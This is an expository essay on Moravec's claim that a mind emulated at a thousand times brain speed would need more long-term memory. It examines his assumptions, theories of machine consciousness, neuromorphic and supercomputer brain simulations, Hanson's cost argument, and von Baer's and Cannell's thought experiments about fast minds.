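# Subjective time and long-term memory in a mind running a thousand times faster

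## Moravec's claim and what it assumes

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children*, a book about the future of robots and human intelligence. In it he argued that a human mind moved from its brain into a computer could think a thousand times faster. It would then need a bigger memory, because it would live through something like a hundred years, a subjective century, in each calendar month.

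An emulation is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as the brain's owner did. Nobody has made one of a human brain. The speed-up factor is how many times faster than the original brain an emulation runs, which is 1,000 in Moravec's example. External time is what a clock in the outside world measures. Simulated time is external time multiplied by the speed-up factor, or how long the original brain would have needed for the same activity. It measures brain activity in years, whether or not anyone lives through them.

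### The surgeon and the speed control

Moravec (1989) gives the fullest short account in *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book. A patient lies in an operating room next to a computer with no program to run. A robot surgeon numbs the skull but not the brain, so the patient is awake throughout. The surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand equipped with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the first few millimetres and detect the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a general understanding of how human brains work to write a program that models the top layer of tissue. The program receives copies of the real layer's inputs, and the surgeon corrects it until its outputs nearly match the real ones.

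The patient then tests the program. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes in the surgeon's hand replace the natural signals with the program's output where the layer connects to the rest of the brain. The patient should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer, which no longer affects anything, and moves a fraction of a millimetre deeper. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty, then lifts the hand out. The old body dies, and the patient opens their eyes in a manufactured one.

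The computer has a control labelled "speed". It was set to "slow" during the operation because the simulated layers had to keep step with the living ones. Now the patient turns it to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster. Moravec says the patient will have hours to respond to situations that used to demand an instant reaction, and time to work out the equations of motion of a dropped object before deciding whether to catch it. His figures are a little generous. One external second is just under 17 minutes of simulated time, and an hour of thought takes 3.6 seconds outside. An object that falls one metre is in the air for less than half a second, which gives the patient seven and a half minutes, enough to work out the equations if the patient already knows some physics.

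Moravec mentions memory a paragraph later, almost as an aside. He says a mind at this speed will first have to hold off boredom. It will then need more short-term memory because its thoughts will grow so complex, and more long-term memory because "a month's worth of events will occupy a subjective span of a century".

Short-term memory is the small store that holds what a person is thinking about now. Long-term memory keeps facts, skills and events for hours to decades. Macmillan's *Memory as the Representation of Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, gives balancing on a bicycle as an example of a remembered skill, which one tests by watching a person ride. A person can lose the ability to form new long-term memories while short-term memory still works. Godwin, in *Remembering the Future*, describes a patient called Henry who could hold on to newly learned facts for about 20 seconds. An emulation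 of Henry could run through a subjective century without any enlargement of its long-term memory, because hardly any new facts or events would get into it. So the need for more memory depends on how much of the century the mind keeps, not on the century's length alone.

### When the century entered the story

Moravec had been telling the story for more than ten years before he added the century. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), which he first dated July 1976, already has the surgeon, the speed control and the factor of a thousand, though the surgeon works through clumps of about 100 neurons instead of layers. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he added a field trip to a neutron star, where a mind made of nuclear matter might think a million times faster than one based on chemistry. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986) keeps both the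 trip and the speed control.

All three of these earlier texts give the transferred mind a larger memory, but none mentions a month or a century. In them, Moravec gives a different reason for the larger memory. Minds that are programs can exchange skills and recollections, and there is far more worth having than any one of them can carry, so each will carry more than a human does today and still have to choose. The 1989 article keeps that passage, but the larger memory is now also necessary because of the passage of time. The neutron star trip changed in the same way. The earlier texts give no durations for it, whereas in the 1989 article the traveller's memories return perhaps a minute later, containing a subjective year of experience. Moravec therefore began converting clock time into lived time somewhere between 1986 and the book. He does so in half a sentence each time, without arguing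 for it.

### How long the month becomes

The conversion is one multiplication:

simulated time = external time × speed-up factor

At a factor of 1,000, one month becomes 1,000 months, which is 83 years and four months rather than a century. A full century would require a factor of 1,200, or 36 and a half days at a factor of 1,000. Moravec errs in the other direction on the neutron star, where he calls a million minutes one year when it is about 1.9. He was plainly using round numbers, and his argument doesn't depend on the 17-year difference.

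| External time | Simulated time at a factor of 1,000 | Simulated time at a factor of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 month | 83 years | 83,000 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

The month is a rather weak example for Moravec's purpose, because people already live for 83 years with the brains they have, and some pass a hundred. A forty-year-old who spent one month at the "fast" setting would have lived 123 years, slightly more than the longest human life on record. A second month, and even more so a full year with its thousand years of simulated time, would extend a person's memory well beyond any human lifespan.

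### Five assumptions

Moravec's half-sentence about memory goes through only if five different things are true.

1. An emulation has experiences. If it merely behaves as its owner did, nobody lives through the century.

2. It can run that fast. Moravec had some reason for optimism, since neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second and the computer components of the 1980s switched billions of times. But a brain has a great many neurons working at once. Scaling up from the retina, Moravec estimated that a computer needs 10 trillion instructions per second just to keep pace with a brain, so a thousandfold speed-up needs 10 quadrillion. By the same estimate the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer when he wrote, would have run an emulation ten thousand times slower than life. One day of thought would have taken it 27 years.

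3. Faster running means more lived time. The emulation passes through 83 years' worth of brain activity in a month. Someone could grant this and still hold that experience keeps to the outside clock, so that the fast mind has a very crowded month and no century at all.

4. Something fills that time. Moravec's wording is odd here. If a month's worth of events spreads out over a century, there are still only a month's worth of events, and it is hard to see why they should need more room than a month's events usually do. The memory has to grow only if the mind supplies the rest itself, by thinking and reading, or by living in surroundings that run as fast as it does.

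5. Human memory is too small for what the time contains. Moravec attaches no capacity to this remark, and ordinary memory does not work by keeping everything until the space runs out. As Bauer (2015), in *Development of episodic and autobiographical memory*, points out, some memories of events last for a very long time while many other experiences vanish soon after they happen. A mind that forgets at that rate may get through a century with much less storage than the calendar suggests.

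The assumption that an emulation has experiences differs from the other four in that no measurement of speed or storage bears on it.

### Whether anyone is there

In 1986, Moravec defended his view of mind transfer under the name "pattern identity". He wrote that a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", and that the matter carrying the process is replaceable. He contrasted this with "body identity", the view that a copy is an impostor however good it is. Pattern identity is about who the emulation is, and it assumes that the emulation is somebody. For that assumption, Moravec relies on functionalism, the view that a mind is what a system does, whatever its material. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) define computational functionalism, the version that matters for computers, as the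 thesis that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If that is correct, a program that performs a brain's computations has that brain's experiences, and it continues to have them when its speed is set to "fast".

Functionalism is a respectable position in science as well as philosophy. Global neuronal workspace theory, a leading theory of consciousness, fits it well. According to Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*, consciousness in this theory comes from features of the brain's architecture, chiefly a small shared workspace that holds one percept, thought or memory at a time. Under this theory, a machine with the same architecture would also be conscious.

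The button is a poor test of all this. The program is designed to send the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did, so the parts that control speech receive the same input, and the patient will report no difference whether or not there was one. A functionalist can reply that it is too strange to believe that a person's experience could fade layer by layer while they sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. That is a serious argument, but it rests on what we find credible, and the operation adds nothing we could not have thought of beforehand.

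The best-developed theory on the other side is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi originated. It starts with physical parts and their effects on one another. The current state of a set of parts narrows down what they could have been doing a moment ago and what they can do next. Integrated information, written Φ (phi), measures how much of this constraint is lost when the set is cut in two where its halves are most weakly connected. If nothing is lost, Φ is zero and the set is two separate things rather than a whole. According to IIT, consciousness belongs to whichever set of parts has the maximum Φ, and a larger Φ means more consciousness.

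Φ depends on how a system's parts act on each other, so two systems can do the same thing and differ in Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives an example from the IIT literature of three small systems that compute the same function and go through the same overall states. One forms a single whole with a high Φ, another forms a whole with less structure and a lower Φ, and the third splits into two smaller wholes with very little Φ. A functionalist who looks at what the three systems do has no grounds for telling them apart.

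Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, applied this to something very close to Moravec's patient, a computer whose software simulates a human brain down to its synapses. They argued that the simulated brain has only a simulated Φ, which produces no experience, just as a computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the machine. Assessing the computer's own Φ means examining its transistors, each of which connects to only a few others. Tononi and Koch suspected that the machine would break down into many tiny wholes with almost no Φ, each existing at the time scale of the computer's clock.

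Findlay and colleagues later fully analysed pairs of small systems made of simple on-off units, in which one system, a basic stored-program computer, perfectly simulates the other. Under IIT, the two did not have the same experience, whatever function the simulated system performed. The researchers concluded that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons, without replicating the experience. Albantakis (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, had already argued more generally that IIT's verdict on a computer does not depend on the software it runs. It should not depend on speed either. Turning Moravec's control to "fast" makes the machine run more steps per second but doesn't change its wiring, so under IIT the patient does not experience a century during the month, or even a month.

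IIT rules out consciousness in conventional computers, but Albantakis allows that a silicon brain could be conscious in the way people are, provided that its physical parts affect one another much as neurons do. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) still describes the theory as holding that a serial machine cannot acquire the right causal structure by simulating it. Biological naturalism, which Seth discusses at length in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, is stricter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* summarises it as the claim that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate, which would exclude the silicon brain as well.

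IIT would count against Moravec's claim if it were true, and it has some evidence behind it. Tononi and Koch report that when researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, the response is widespread and complex in people who are awake but local or stereotyped in deep sleep and under several anaesthetics. But these results all come from brains, and a functionalist would expect much the same, since a brain that has stopped passing signals around has also stopped doing what it does when awake. On computers, IIT has the same problem as the button. Tononi and Koch accept that a network with no feedback, and therefore zero Φ, could in principle match a human's outward behaviour for a limited time. If so, nothing the network or the human says could show which one is conscious. Critics have built an objection to IIT on this, the "unfolding argument", which is still under debate according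 to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025). Some neuroscientists go much further. Dean Buonomano, one of the many co-authors of *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), told Middlebrooks in *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (2025) that IIT is a theory of fundamental physics, not of neuroscience.

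None of this refutes IIT or establishes functionalism. From here on, we assume that the emulation has experiences, because Moravec intended it to and because otherwise the century could not seem long to anyone. Part of the argument still applies if functionalism is false. An emulation with no inner life would still have to behave as its owner would have behaved after 83 more years, so it would need to store whatever its owner would have remembered from those years.

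## Chips that run model neurons faster than life, and what speed costs

Hardware that runs at Moravec's speed already exists, on a very small scale. BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University in Germany, contains electronic circuits that behave like neurons and synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) gives its speed as roughly 1,000 times that of living neurons. One chip has 512 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion.

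### How a small circuit outruns a neuron

A computer normally imitates a neuron by storing its voltage as a number, calculating how much that number should change over the next fraction of a millisecond, updating it, and repeating. In BrainScaleS, each neuron is instead a circuit with a real voltage, which rises and falls in the same pattern as a living neuron's. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) calls this method "physical modeling."

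The speed comes from the electrical properties of the components. A neuron's membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, and slowly leaks it. In the simplest model the voltage V obeys

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − E) + I

where C is the capacitance, g measures how easily charge leaks away, E is the resting voltage and I is the current arriving from other neurons. The ratio C/g is the time constant, which determines how quickly the voltage settles after a disturbance. In living neurons it is typically around ten milliseconds. A circuit can obey the same equation with a different C and g. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), the BrainScaleS engineers ran their transistors at large currents to make them more precise, and used small capacitors. A large g and a small C make a short time constant, so everything happens in the same order and proportion as in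 the neuron, but in microseconds.

The engineers can't turn off the speedup, because the circuits can't produce time constants long enough to interact with the world in real time. Ilmberger and Schemmel mention that users can lower the factor of 1,000 within limits, but Moravec's patient couldn't slow to normal speed on this machine.

Every neuron has its own circuit and all the circuits work at once, so a large network runs as fast as a small one. An ordinary processor can update a thousand neurons in turn, but each analogue circuit runs continuously and can model only one neuron. The number of physical circuits therefore limits the size of the network, as Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) explain in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*.

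One BrainScaleS-2 chip has only 131,072 synapses, or 256 for each neuron, while a neuron in the cortex receives several thousand. Ilmberger and Schemmel plan to connect 120 chips in one rack, for about 61,000 neurons and 15 million synapses. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, which would take about 760 million chips. Delays between chips also become a problem at this speed. A pulse takes up to 1.3 microseconds to travel from one chip to another, which is 1.3 milliseconds of simulated time. That is tolerable because it is about a tenth of a typical membrane time constant, but the larger rack would add another 0.4 microseconds, and hundreds of millions of chips would fill many buildings, making the delays longer still. Sandberg points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that very fast computers have to be small, because their parts cannot exchange signals faster than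 light.

### A year in 53 minutes

The older BrainScaleS-1 is faster still, typically running 10,000 times faster than life. It is a whole silicon wafer, 20 centimetres across, whose 384 chips hold up to about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) used it to run a test similar to Moravec's month. They loaded a model of a patch of cortex, measured how often its neurons fired, and measured again 53 minutes later, after more than a year of simulated time.

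Schmidt and colleagues had to shrink the model of cortex to fit it on the wafer. The original, which Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014, covers everything beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The smaller version kept 7,712 neurons and about 2.4 million synapses, less than 1 per cent of the original synapses, and the remaining ones were strengthened to compensate. Some connections were missing because the wafer had no free route for them. Such losses are common enough that *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) offers methods for predicting them.

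The neurons are also very simple. The full BrainScaleS neuron has two equations, one for its voltage and one for a current that lets it adapt to its own recent activity. It has no branches, no internal chemistry and no hormones acting on it.

The synapses in this model had fixed strengths, so nothing that happened during the year could change how the network behaved afterwards. For a question about memory, this is the model's most important omission. The firing stayed stable, as the researchers expected, which made the run a good test of the hardware, but a person who went through a year in this way would remember none of it. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) describes a later chip, BrainScaleS-2, with two small processors that can read the state of the neurons during a run and adjust the synapses. Learning at a thousand times normal speed is therefore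 possible in principle, in a network of 512 neurons.

The factor of 10,000 also applies only to the run itself. Configuring the wafer takes about a minute the first time. After that, adjusting the model and running it for ten simulated seconds takes about ten external seconds, so an experiment that short is no faster than life. In another network with high firing rates, Schmidt and colleagues recorded only 30 neurons, because the links off the wafer could not carry every neuron's pulses.

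### Larger brains on slower machines

Conventional computers can simulate far more neurons in far more detail, but they run more slowly. In 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki in Tokyo simulated the entire cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model divides each neuron into hundreds of interacting compartments, and that Fugaku took no more than 32 seconds to simulate each second of activity.

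Arkhipov called that speed impressive, and it is for such a detailed model, since many much smaller ones run thousands of times slower than life. At this rate, though, Fugaku would take nearly 2,700 years to simulate the 83 years of Moravec's month. The model also has no plasticity, meaning its connections do not change with experience. It lacks neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole regions of the brain respond, and its sensory input is crude.

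Size alone is no longer the obstacle to simulating a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report a simulation with as many neurons (86 billion) and synapses (100 trillion) as a human brain, run on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They derived its wiring from brain scans, which show how regions connect but not how individual neurons do.

Progress in speed is best documented for the model of a square millimetre of cortex that Schmidt and colleagues had to shrink. In *Constructive community race*, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) trace how it became the standard test for brain simulators. When the model appeared in 2014, simulating one second took several minutes. SpiNNaker, a machine in Manchester designed for brain models, took 20 seconds in 2018 and one second a year later. By 2023 neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips, ran the model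 20 times faster than life. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) report the latest record, 22.7 times, in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. They used four Graphcore processors designed for machine learning.

| Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | External seconds per simulated second | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku (2025) | almost 10 million | 26 billion | 32 | 1/32 |
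| SpiNNaker (2018) | 77,000 | 300 million | 20 | 1/20 |
| SpiNNaker (2019) | 77,000 | 300 million | 1 | 1 |
| neuroAIx (2023) | 77,000 | 300 million | 0.05 | 20 |
| Four Graphcore processors (2026) | 77,000 | 300 million | 0.044 | 22.7 |
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 512 | 131,072 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| BrainScaleS-1, one wafer | 7,712 | 2.4 million | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Fugaku's neurons are much more elaborate than the rest. Still, every network that has reached a factor of 1,000 is smaller than a square millimetre of cortex. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, people who build digital simulators are currently aiming for a factor of 100 rather than 1,000.

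None of these systems is an emulation, either. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve that word for a model that produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain does. They contrast it with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. The simulated square millimetre of cortex contains nobody's memories, because Potjans and Diesmann connected its neurons at random, following the average wiring of rat and cat brains.

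### Why a gigahertz chip is not a million-fold mind

Schöfmann and colleagues used Graphcore processors to simulate a piece of brain the size of a pinhead 22.7 times faster than life. Comparing the processors' clock speed with a neuron's firing rate would suggest a much larger speedup. The processors tick 1.85 billion times a second, while a fast neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, a ratio of 18.5 million.

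Their figures show where the rest went. The simulation moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so a simulated second takes 10,000 steps. At 22.7 times real time, each step lasts 4.4 microseconds, or about 8,000 clock cycles. In each step the program updates every neuron and notes which ones have fired, gathers the pulses into lists, sends the lists to the processor cores that need them, and looks up every synapse each pulse must pass through.

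On average, about 25 of the 77,000 neurons fire in a step. Each connects to 3,880 others, so the program has to find about 96,000 synapses, read their strengths and delays from memory, and add the results to the right neurons. The four processors split this among 35,328 threads, or separate streams of work, so each handles fewer than three synapses on average. Three additions take far fewer than 8,000 ticks, but the pulses fall unevenly, and the busiest thread has several times the average load while the others wait for it. The threads also have to identify the pulses they need to process, exchange data with distant cores, and combine their results before the next step can begin. Updating the neurons, the part that most resembles thinking in the naive comparison, takes the least time.

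Memory is the main problem. A processor can multiply two numbers much faster than it can fetch them from a separate memory chip, especially when they are scattered unpredictably, as a neuron's targets are. Schöfmann and colleagues owe their record largely to a design that gives each core its own small memory, from which it can fetch a number in six ticks. They used four processors because the network would not fit on fewer. When they tried eight, the simulation slowed to at most 15.6 times life speed.

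Even with unlimited money, adding machines does not always make a simulation faster. More machines help with work that can happen all at once, but the state of a brain at one moment depends on its state the moment before. The time steps therefore have to be computed in order, and extra machines may only lengthen the wait between them. At a factor of 1,000, a step would last a tenth of a microsecond, or 185 clock ticks. That is enough time for about 30 fetches in a row from the nearest memory and nothing else.

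The two large simulations have the same problem on a bigger scale. Feng and colleagues put the mouse-cortex run at about 7.3 quadrillion calculations per second, less than 2 per cent of what Fugaku can do. CerebroSim reportedly used around 1 per cent of its nodes' peak performance. Its messages averaged 357 bytes, but the network links work well only with messages of several thousand bytes. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between machines, rather than raw processing, now limit simulations of mammalian brains.

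*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues against using the same comparison between clock speeds and neurons to judge how fast AI models think. On Nvidia's A100, a chip with a 1.41-gigahertz clock, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and an efficient one takes about 100. A language model that does 200 efficient ones in a row for each token, a word or part of a word, can therefore produce only 50 tokens a second. The chip and the figure are both old now, but the 2026 cortex simulation still needed 8,000 clock ticks for each useful step. One commenter objected that engineers could build a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in a model and run the model about a million times faster than a brain, using some 2,400 times more hardware. BrainScaleS makes a similar trade of hardware for speed. The commenter didn't expect anyone to do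 this for AI models, because slower hardware that many users share is worth more money.

So we learn little about what existing computers can do by comparing clock speeds. The Heidelberg chips are good evidence that no law of physics forbids a thousandfold speed-up, but nobody has combined that speed with a network anywhere near the size of a brain.

### Moravec's ten trillion instructions

Moravec avoided the clock-speed mistake by estimating the work a whole brain does, which he put at 10 trillion instructions per second. A mind running a thousand times faster would need 10 quadrillion. The Fugaku supercomputer performs more than 400 quadrillion operations per second, so by his estimate it should be able to run forty human minds at that speed. In fact, it runs a mouse's cortex at 1/32 of normal speed.

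Moravec later raised his estimate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he used the same method but arrived at 100 trillion instructions per second for a brain, and therefore 100 quadrillion for the fast mind. Fugaku would still be more than fast enough by that estimate. The discrepancy arises because Moravec assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without representing each neuron. Spread over 100 billion neurons, his estimate gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, which he says is probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. The Fugaku simulation, going by its reported performance, performed roughly 25 billion calculations per neuron for each simulated second.

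The range from 1,000 to 25 billion leaves much room for disagreement about what an emulation needs. If Moravec's surgeon could replace a layer of brain with a short program that has the same inputs and outputs, there is already enough computing power for a thousandfold speed-up. Nobody has written such a program for any part of the human cortex, and it would have to reproduce both what the tissue does now and how it will change as its owner learns. If an emulation has to simulate every branch of every neuron, a thousandfold speed-up is very far off.

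The simple neurons of the cortex benchmark fall in between, and they allow a rough estimate of the electricity needed. Schöfmann and colleagues measured 13 billionths of a joule each time a pulse crosses a synapse, counting only the processors. With 100 trillion synapses and the same average firing rate, a brain-sized network would draw about 4 megawatts at normal speed, compared with about 20 watts for a real brain. At 1,000 times that speed it would draw 4 gigawatts, the output of about four large nuclear reactors. Simulating 83 years would take the same total energy at either speed, provided that efficiency does not suffer, but the faster network would use it all in a month.

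### Hanson's argument about cost

The economist Robin Hanson based an argument on this difference between the costs of speed and memory. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulations running at many different speeds. While finishing it, he asked AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, for rough figures on the brain's memory and computing power. Grace (2015) set out Hanson's reasoning in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*.

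Suppose that Anna and Ben are emulations and Anna runs twice as fast. She needs about twice as much computing power, which costs about twice as much. But the contents of her brain take up no more room than Ben's, so the two pay the same for storage. In symbols, the cost of running an emulation for an hour of external time is

cost = c × s + m

where s is the speed-up factor, c is the price of enough computing to run the emulation at human speed, and m is the price of storing it. For a fast emulation nearly all the cost is computing, so running at half the speed halves the bill. For a very slow one nearly all the cost is storage, and slowing down further saves almost nothing. The two costs are equal when s = m/c. Hanson wanted to know this speed because he expected the slowest emulations to run at about that rate.

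Using AI Impacts' figures, Hanson put the speed at one ten-billionth of human speed, within a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. Grace notes that a mind running at the middle speed since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

Hanson's figures for slow minds also apply to Moravec's fast one. Raising the speed from 10^−10 to 1,000 multiplies the computing cost by 10^13 and leaves the storage cost unchanged, so at Moravec's speed computing would cost about ten trillion times as much as storage, or a billion times as much at the low end of the range. By these figures, the larger memory that Moravec asks for would add almost nothing to the total cost. Storing a thousand times as much data as a human brain holds would raise it by one part in ten billion, or at worst by one part in a million.

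The argument depends on cost doubling when speed doubles. The Graphcore result suggests that it doesn't, since doubling the hardware there made the simulation slower. If each further increase in speed costs more than the last, computing takes up a larger share of the total cost and extra storage a smaller one. That would make fast minds less likely, but it wouldn't weaken the conclusion about memory.

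### Memory that can keep up

A more damaging objection is that Hanson's storage only has to keep its contents, whereas a running emulation has to read a synapse every time a pulse reaches it. In the simulation by Schöfmann and colleagues, each synapse takes up seven bytes, so 100 trillion synapses would need 700 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen ordinary hard disks. But at a factor of 1,000, with the firing rate of the cortex benchmark, the program would have to read about two million terabytes every second. That is some 15 times the theoretical maximum for the fast memory of all 18,432 LineShine nodes combined, and scattered reads never come close to that maximum.

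Fast memory is also much scarcer than slow memory. Each LineShine node has 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory and only 64 of the fast kind. The Graphcore processors have even faster memory, but each holds less than a gigabyte, so storing just the synapses of a human brain would take about 750,000 processors.

CerebroSim saves storage space by regenerating many of its synapses from a formula when it needs them, instead of storing them, but this doesn't solve the shortage here. The formula gives only a synapse's original strength. Once experience has altered the synapse, the program has to store the change, and a mind with 83 years of new memories would presumably have altered a great many.

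Moravec's own figures suggest a much higher price for memory relative to processing. In 1998 he observed that computers have always had about one megabyte of memory for each million instructions per second, and that buyers maintain this ratio by spending their next dollar on whichever of speed or memory would help more. He thought that the brain had the same ratio. If we take this to mean that a computer fit for a human mind at normal speed costs about as much in memory as in processing, Hanson's break-even point moves from 10^−10 to 1. At a factor of 1,000, computing would then cost a thousand times as much as memory instead of ten trillion times, so giving the patient a thousand times more memory would double the total cost.

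The enormous gap between the two results comes partly from the type of memory and partly from Moravec's low estimate of the processing a brain does. Hanson assumed that computing and storage would keep getting cheaper at similar rates, as they had in the past. For a thousandfold larger memory to cost as much as the computing, storage would have to become ten billion times more expensive relative to computing than his middle estimate implies, or a million times more at the favourable end of his range. Neither change is likely for disks. Even with Moravec's ratio, somebody who can pay for a thousand brains' worth of computing can probably afford to spend twice as much.

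It matters much more whether the mind can think without constantly consulting its new memories. If it needs them only now and then, their storage can be slow and cheap, within limits. A hard disk takes about ten milliseconds to find something, which a mind running 1,000 times faster might experience as ten seconds of trying to remember a name. Flash memory takes about a tenth of a millisecond, or a tenth of a second of simulated time, which nobody would notice.

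A brain has no separate store of this sort, as far as anyone knows. Moravec wrote in 1998 that, on the best evidence, most of its memory is in the synapses, which also do the thinking. An emulation with a thousand times as many synapses, each as busy as before, would need a thousand times the computing power on top of the thousandfold speed-up, or a million times the computing power of a single brain at normal speed. Getting the nearly free memory of Hanson's argument would require a way to move memories from the synapses to a disk and put them back when the mind wants them.

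## A fast mind in a slow world: von Baer's month-long life and Cannell's million-fold thinker

In an 1860s lecture called *Which Conception of Living Nature Is the Right One?*, more than a century before *Mind Children*, the naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer asked how the world would look to a person who lived a thousand times faster. Von Baer studied Arctic permafrost and became known as the father of embryology, according to Neuroscience Of's *The Psychology of Connecting to Deep Time*. He argued that people can't help measuring nature by themselves. They measure distance in feet and paces, and they measure time by how quickly they can take in an impression, which he put at between a sixth and a tenth of a second. In his view, nature would look different to them if that interval changed.

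### A life of 29 days

Von Baer imagined a long human life, 80 years or 29,200 days, cut to a thousandth of its length, so that a person grows frail at 29 days old. Their heart beats a thousand times faster than ours, and they take in six to ten impressions between beats, as we do.

Such a person could watch a rifle bullet go by. A modern one leaves the barrel at about 900 metres per second, which would look to them like 90 centimetres per second, a slow walking pace. They would see the sun rise 29 times. If their life began at new moon, they would remember a thin crescent from childhood that grew full, lit the nights for years and then shrank away, and in old age they would conclude that the nights would stay dark. They would know of winter only from their ancestors' writings. Von Baer thought they might doubt those stories of white ground and solid water, much as his own contemporaries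 doubted that ice had once covered the temperate countries.

Von Baer then divided the lifespan by a thousand again, leaving a life of about 40 minutes. A philosopher among these people, born at six on a summer evening, would tell the grandchildren that the sun had been sinking ever since and that the world would probably end when it was gone. Grass, flowers and even running animals would appear motionless. Every sound we can hear would be too low for them to hear, and only their fellow humans would seem alive. Von Baer remarked that they would find the rest of nature desolate and boring.

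The psychologist William James retold all this in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) but combined the two cases. His being lives for less than a month, yet sees a sun that stands still and a moon that hardly changes, which sounds more like the 40-minute life. Both descriptions are right, but over different periods. At a factor of 1,000, the sun moves about half its own width in 16 subjective waking hours, so a person would not see it move but would know from experience that it does.

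James also had a theory of why a fast life should feel as full as a slow one. He held that we are directly aware of only a short stretch of time, the "specious present", lasting from a few seconds to perhaps a minute. Each impression leaves activity in the brain that takes a while to fade, and he proposed that the overlap between fading and fresh activity gives us our sense of duration. If impressions arrived and faded ten times as fast, the specious present would contain as many events and feel just as long. An emulation running a thousand times faster speeds up both, so by this account a specious present of 12 seconds would fit into 12 milliseconds of external time. James admitted that he was guessing about the brain. The closest he came to evidence was the effect of hashish, which can make the start of a sentence seem long ago by the time the speaker reaches the end.

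Von Baer's person differs from Moravec's patient only in lifespan. An eighty-year life at six to ten impressions a second contains between 15 and 25 billion impressions. The 29-day life contains the same number, because von Baer shortened the life by the same factor as he sped it up, so an ordinary memory is large enough for it. The patient's program doesn't wear out after a month. After a year on "fast" it has taken in roughly 190 to 320 billion impressions and is still running.

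So speed by itself puts no extra load on long-term memory. An emulation that ran at normal speed for a thousand years would have the same trouble remembering them, and running a thousand times faster only means that the trouble comes within the first year. Von Baer's people have a second advantage over the patient, because everybody they know is as fast as they are, while the patient may be the only fast mind there is.

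### Waiting for a sentence to end

In *Fast Minds and Slow Computers*, a 2011 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Jacob Cannell imagined an artificial brain running a million times faster than a human one. It was made of memristors, electronic components that behave somewhat like synapses. He based the factor of a million on the switching speed of electronics, which greatly overstates how fast real processors simulate neurons. But his account of what happens next doesn't depend on the exact factor.

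His fast thinker experiences a year about every 30 seconds, so everything it might use seems slow. A gigahertz computer seems to run at a kilohertz, and compiling a simple program takes a subjective year. No graphics processor can draw 60 million pictures a second, so the thinker is in effect sitting in a dark room with a text terminal. The table gives some ordinary waits at both speeds.

| Event outside | External time | At a factor of 1,000 | At a factor of 1,000,000 |
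|---|---|---|---|
| One frame of video | 1/60 second | 17 seconds | 4.6 hours |
| A web page loads | 2 seconds | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| Someone says a ten-word sentence | 4 seconds | 67 minutes | 46 days |
| A friend sleeps | 8 hours | 11 months | 910 years |

At a factor of 1,000, the waits are tiresome but familiar. Cannell's program takes a little over eight subjective hours to compile, so the mind can leave it running overnight, as programmers once did with jobs on shared mainframes. Conversation is affected most, because each spoken word lasts nearly seven subjective minutes and short-term memory loses a sound long before then. The mind would have to record the sentence and play it back at its own speed.

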